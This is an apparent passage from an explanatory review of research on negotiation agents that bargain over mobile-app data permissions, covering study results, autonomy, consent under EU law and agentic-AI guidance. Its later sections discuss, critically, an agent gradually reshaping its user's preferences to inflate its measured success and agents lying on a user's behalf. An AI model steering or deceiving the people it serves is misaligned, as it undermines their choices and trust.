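On average, participants who could negotiate gave access to their data over 2.5 times as often as those in the take-it-or-leave-it group. Most of this increase did not depend on an agent. Compared with the take-it-or-leave-it group, people negotiating by hand shared their app lists 3.5 times as often, and those with the type-based agent nearly four times as often. They shared messages almost twice as often by hand and nearly three times as often with the agent. The agent may have increased message sharing, but the 2017 paper found similar sharing rates with and without it.

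The study's design also limited sharing in the take-it-or-leave-it group. The app chose the bundles at random, so each type of data was missing from about half of them. Even a participant who accepted every bundle could share only about half as much as a willing negotiator. A real service would ask for the data it wanted, so the gap between the groups might be smaller.

Participants regretted about 16% of their disclosures, with no significant difference between the groups. At that rate, sharing 2.5 times as much means about 2.5 times as many regretted disclosures. Filipczuk and colleagues still present the result as good news, since people shared more without regretting a larger proportion of what they shared.

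Contacts had the highest regret rate, 27.78%, and app lists the lowest, 3.55%. The 2022 paper calls these figures sharing rates, which cannot be right, because it also describes app lists as often shared. Filipczuk's thesis reports the same numbers in a passage about regret. A high regret rate for contacts would also fit people's reluctance to share them in the 2016 pilot. People often regretted sharing a particular photo or contact rather than photos or contacts in general, and an agent that can only switch a whole type of data on or off can't prevent that.

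### Did it save any effort?

The 2017 study found no sign that the agent saved people work, though it was meant to. Neither participants' workload ratings nor the time they took differed significantly between the agent and random settings. Those with the agent requested more quotes themselves (223 against 194, or 6.8 per person against 5.9 over the eight rounds), but participants varied enough that this difference could have arisen by chance.

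In the 2022 paper, the type-based agent has the lowest effort score, and Filipczuk and colleagues conclude that negotiation can be less demanding than take-it-or-leave-it. They report no significance test for this comparison. A t-test on their published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the difference could easily be chance. The gap between the type-based agent and negotiating by hand is more convincing, with a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction for comparing several groups. If the researchers recruited the by-hand group separately, that gap could also reflect differences between the participants. The 2017 comparison is better evidence because the researchers recruited both groups for the same experiment.

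Baarslag and colleagues suspect that the agent saved no effort because participants didn't know about it, so they checked every setting themselves. They expect people who know about an agent and have come to trust it to leave more decisions to it. This is plausible, but neither study tested it, so it is still largely unclear whether the agent would save effort for people who knew about it. Hiding the agent did make the accuracy results cleaner.

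### Students, points and a simulated service

All the participants were students at one university, and the app gave them nothing except money. People who want a map or a messaging service to work may weigh their privacy quite differently. Participants received between £5 and £10. The researchers had told them that more points meant more money, but anyone with fewer than 500 points got £5, so extra disclosures below that mark earned them nothing more.

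The simulated service was also unusually easy to bargain with. It paid the same for photos as for a list of apps, because its quotes depended only on how many types of data a person shared. It did not change its prices in response to earlier offers, and the agent knew the price ranges from the start. A real company would probably pay more for some types of data than others, and the agent would have to learn those prices while bargaining. A second or third quote could then be worth requesting, and the agent's search strategy would start to matter.

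## When does an agent truly represent the person it negotiates for?

The Southampton agent only proposed deals, and its users made the final choice. An agent that closes deals by itself has to represent its user much more fully. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues set out what this would take in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017). At the time, software could not negotiate even a routine agreement such as renewing a phone contract.

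### Three kinds of autonomy

The paper divides an agent's autonomy into three properties and gives examples of software that is strong in each.

| Property | Meaning | Example | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient | Can do its job without help | Programs that place last-second bids on eBay | They follow simple rules fixed in advance |
| Self-directed | Is free to choose how to reach its goals | Agents in the yearly negotiation competition | Someone else has to supply the user's preferences |
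| Interdependent | Can influence its user and be influenced by her | Inspire, a system that trains people to negotiate and assists them | People still make most of the decisions |

Researchers have mostly developed these properties separately, and Baarslag and colleagues suggest this may be why so few agents can really represent people. They propose work on three themes: accurate representation of the user, a long-term perspective, and user trust. Each theme involves at least two of the properties, and they argue researchers have to advance all three together.

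Suppose an agent renews a household's energy contract every month. It needs to keep asking the residents what they want, because their preferences change. They will answer its questions and let it sign contracts only if they trust it, and they will stop trusting it if it acts on wishes they no longer have.

The paper is a research agenda and has no experiment to support this argument. Its own examples also suggest that the argument doesn't hold for every kind of negotiation. Bidding and trading programs became widely used despite having little besides self-sufficiency, presumably because their users want something simple, such as an item below a certain price. The argument is more convincing for personal data, because users find it hard to say what they want.

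### More than the terms of the deal

A utility function normally covers only the terms of an agreement. Baarslag and colleagues point to the psychologist Jared Curhan's finding that people also care about whether they lost face, whether the other side listened, and whether the negotiation was good for the relationship. People also judge a deal by what they think the other side is getting. The map app user might be happy with £1 off in return for her location until she learns that the maker earns £1.50 from it. An agent using her weights would value the deal at 0.70 both before and after she learned this.

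If people's answers depend on what they know about the other side, whoever writes the agent's questions can influence the answers. An agent can then follow its user's stated preferences exactly and still get her a deal she would have rejected if the agent had described it differently.

### When preferences change

Preferences also change over time. In a longer version of the paper, Baarslag and his co-authors give the example of people whose views on renewable energy change after living within sight of wind turbines. An agent that keeps using old answers will pursue goals its user has given up. They propose that the agent recheck its user model whenever the expected benefit exceeds the burden of asking.

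They also mention the more troubling possibility that an agent that knows how its user's preferences develop could guide her experiences so that she comes to want things that are easier to get. They describe this as an opportunity, but it exposes a weakness in using utility to measure success. The map app user has a weight of 0.4 on the discount and 0.5 on her contacts, so sharing everything for £2 off is worth 0.40 to her. If an agent gradually taught her to care less about her contacts, until the weights were 0.8 on the discount and 0.1 on her contacts, the same deal would be worth 0.80. The agent's measured performance would double even though it hadn't got her better terms.

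An accurate agent could also have the opposite effect and keep its user's preferences from changing. In the 2017 permission study, Baarslag and colleagues noticed that some participants tried new combinations of data because the proposed settings differed from what they would have chosen, and they did not necessarily regret the results. An agent that always proposed what its user already did would remove such prompts. The researchers call this the *padded room effect*, in which a mechanism meant to make people safer or more comfortable stops them from exploring, and perhaps from changing their minds for the better. They compare it to the filter bubble on social media, where people mostly see views they already hold.

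The study did not show that this happens. Participants with the agent requested slightly more quotes than the others, whereas the padded room effect would lead them to request fewer, and the agent was probably too inaccurate to produce the effect. But the possibility complicates the researchers' measure of success, which was how few settings people changed. A user might leave a setting alone either because it suits her or because she has never considered anything else.

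The agent could occasionally propose something unfamiliar. With personal data, proposals to share less than usual would be safer, because a user who regrets losing a reward can share the data next time, but she can't take back a photo that a company has already copied.

### Permissions are too coarse

Participants often regretted sharing one particular photo or contact, so Baarslag and colleagues concluded that a model based on whole permissions is too coarse to capture what people want. A single weight for "photos" cannot show that a user would happily share her holiday pictures but not a picture of her passport. The agent's utility function also counts only the user's own gains and losses, even though contact details belong to other people, a problem that participants in the 2016 pilot had noticed.

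The situation matters as well as the type of data. In *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*, Mendes, Brandão and colleagues lent 93 people in Portugal phones loaded with the participants' own apps for at least a week. When an app tried to use sensitive data, the phone asked the participant whether to allow it and whether she had expected the request, then reused her answer for 30 minutes. The apps made an average of 837 requests per person per day, too many to ask about individually. Each participant answered about 25 prompts a day, for a total of 65,261, and participants allowed 66% of these requests.

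Almost half of the requests were unexpected. Participants allowed 90% of those they expected, and expectation was the best single predictor of their decisions, though its importance varied a lot from person to person. The phones ran Android 9, which normally keeps a permission in place once the user grants it. Mendes and colleagues calculated that this default would have allowed 15% of requests against the participants' explicit wishes. Most participants were young and more than half worked or studied in computing, so the exact figures may not hold for other people. Later versions of Android also give users more control over when apps can use their data. Still, the same person clearly gives different answers about the same type of data in different situations.

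Filipczuk and colleagues suggest that future agents consider signals such as location, time of day and the user's relationships with other people, as well as who receives the data, for what purpose and for how long. Each addition gives the agent more to learn. With three purposes and two situations for each type of data, it could need 30 weights instead of five. As a simpler option, they propose that the agent decide about data that people do not consider sensitive, such as app lists, and leave photos and messages to the user. This would prevent some of the worst mistakes, but the user would still have to make the hardest decisions.

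### What the user has to know

Hiding the agent made the permission studies cleaner, but in real use it would keep the agent from truly representing the person. Someone who doesn't know that software is choosing for her cannot decide whether to let it, correct its assumptions about her or switch to another agent.

Telling her about the agent creates a different problem, because a user who trusts it may accept deals without looking. The permission agent learns from the deals a user accepts, so it can then make similar proposals with more confidence and end up learning from its own suggestions. To avoid this, an agent would have to treat a considered choice differently from a routine tap on "accept", but the Southampton agents could not tell the two apart.

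In their 2017 research agenda, Baarslag and colleagues want users not only to know that an agent exists, but also to understand the consequences of its decisions and set principles for how it may behave. The agent's tactics can stay unpredictable, since a predictable negotiator is easy to exploit. When little is at stake, they think a simple guarantee about the range of outcomes may be enough, such as the price range Uber gives before a ride. For the map app, this could be a promise of at least £1 off with no access to contacts. The user could check such a promise without understanding how the agent bargains.

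They also want the agent to hand decisions back to a person when necessary. The longer version compares the agent to a phone company's helpdesk worker, who can approve deals within certain limits and passes the rest to someone with more authority. This is probably the most practical of their ideas for personal data, because a user can set limits without having to express the value of her privacy as a number.

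### Should such agents spread?

Baarslag and colleagues think negotiation agents could be important to the economy, particularly in energy markets where people are too slow to negotiate every trade. The agents could also help people who dislike bargaining or do it badly. The longer version cites research finding that women's greater reluctance to negotiate their salaries contributes to the gender pay gap.

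The same technology could make things less fair. A fixed price is visible and the same for everyone, whereas negotiation lets a seller charge each customer close to the most she will pay. If only wealthy people had good agents, existing inequalities could grow. The paper concludes that regulation and ethical guidelines are needed to balance the benefits and harms. It also recommends simpler methods, such as a full menu of options, where negotiation adds little. Negotiation arguably added little in the permission studies, where the simulated service priced data only by the number of types. A list of five prices in each round would have worked nearly as well.

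An agent's knowledge of its user could be used against her. A service that learned the permission agent's weights would know the lowest rewards its user would accept, and could offer her only those. Baarslag and his co-authors therefore argue that an agent should learn only what could affect the outcome. For example, if a contract does not include parental leave, the agent negotiating it does not need to know that its user wants to take leave.

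They also ask whether an agent should lie for its user, as human lawyers are to some extent allowed and even expected to do. People may want agents to be honest in general but still choose one that lies if it earns them more. The proposed answer is to hold users responsible for the goals and principles they give their agents. That is reasonable when users have chosen both and understand what the agent does with them, but much harder to defend when a company supplied the agent and the user never looked at its settings.

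### Warnings about paying people for data

Filipczuk and colleagues warn that a service supplying the permission agent could use what it knows about other users, or people's predictable biases, to nudge a user into sharing more. They add that payment could lead people to act against their own interests, and that collecting points could turn the decision into a game that distracts them from what they are giving away. Because a platform has much more power than any single user, the researchers fear a "race to the bottom" in which services fine-tune their rewards to get people to give up more privacy.

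They propose letting users choose among independent and open-source agents. This would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, as long as services do not pay developers for the data their agents deliver. Open code alone would not be enough, because the permission agent's behaviour depends on weights calculated from other people's choices. Somebody who wanted the agent to share more could change those weights without touching the code. Outside experts would need to be able to inspect both the code and the weights.

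Another proposal is for an independent non-profit organisation, such as a data trust, to calculate what data is worth. This could stop a service from underpaying people who do not know the value of their data. Payment would still lead people to give up privacy, because a fair price can be more tempting than an unfair one, particularly to someone short of money. An official price would also leave less to negotiate.

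The paper points to regulation such as the European Union's AI Act, still a proposal when the paper was written, as a remedy for manipulation. The final Act, adopted in 2024, bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An agent that regularly suggested sharing slightly more than its user wanted might never reach that threshold, though the effect across millions of users could be large. Of the three remedies, independent agents best address the paper's warning. None of the three does much about the effect of payment itself, and participants in the permission studies shared their data for a few pounds.

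### Can software give consent under EU law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. According to a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), consent is invalid if it fails any of these four criteria, or if people feel compelled to agree or suffer negative consequences for refusing.

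The definition does not mention software agents, so whether a deal counts as consent depends largely on what the user does herself. In the permission studies, the agent proposed a deal and the participant accepted it. Her acceptance was an affirmative action, but she may not have known enough about what she was accepting. An agent that accepts deals alone has to rely on something the user did earlier. An instruction to share her location with a named map app, for directions only, comes fairly close to specific consent. A weight inferred from her past choices is a much weaker basis for consent, because she has made no statement about this company or this purpose. Consent would probably be hardest to establish with a type-based agent, which relies on other people's choices.

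Digital Watch's *Public consultation* describes draft EU guidelines for the largest online platforms, under which a choice between accepting tracking and paying a fee will rarely count as freely given consent. An agent that could negotiate a middle option might help. But the draft also prohibits platforms from repeating a request for the same purpose within a year, even in slightly altered form. A platform that answered each refusal with a slightly better offer could easily break that rule, so the user's agent might have to start the negotiation.

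EU law may soon make more room for automated consent. Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes the European Commission proposed in 2025, would let people give or refuse consent through automated, machine-readable signals. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the European Data Protection Board welcomes the aim of making compliance easier but insists that simplification must not weaken core data protection rights. Such a signal would resemble the settings in P3P more than a negotiation. It would also leave unclear how closely a general preference has to match a particular request to count as specific and informed consent.

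### Agents with access to people's accounts

In *Computers that Negotiate on our behalf* (2018), Baarslag still listed workable consent for large numbers of connected devices as future work. The 2022 version of the research agenda, a book chapter listed on his website, repeats that truly autonomous negotiators have rarely been deployed. His current project is about coordinating several negotiations at once, for example when a buyer needs items from different sellers.

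Software that acts for consumers has since become much more common, and some personal agents can now send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect. In the 2017 paper's terms, these agents are far more self-sufficient and self-directed than the permission agent. But an agent that can complete a purchase may still not know what its user would have wanted, or what she would have refused to tell the seller.

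In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. The guidance is for organisations that use agents to process personal data, so it does not settle whether a person can delegate her consent, but its classification of agents is useful here. As PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* explains, the guidance describes four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only makes proposals to one that acts while a person watches. The Southampton agent is at the lowest level.

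The guidance also includes a "rule of 2". As the law firm Freshfields summarises it, an agent without human oversight should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to act autonomously. A personal negotiation agent that closed its own deals would combine them almost by definition, because it would read offers from companies with opposing interests, have access to its user's data and preferences, and accept terms for her. The Southampton agent avoided this by leaving acceptance to the user.

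Full autonomy would also require much better predictions. The model that Wu, Yang and colleagues trained in 2025 to predict people's permission choices was right 85.1% of the time. If an agent with that accuracy made the 25 decisions a day that participants in the Portuguese study made, it would get between three and four wrong on average. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies covered different kinds of decisions. Some of the mistakes would be harmless refusals, but others would share data the user wanted to keep private.
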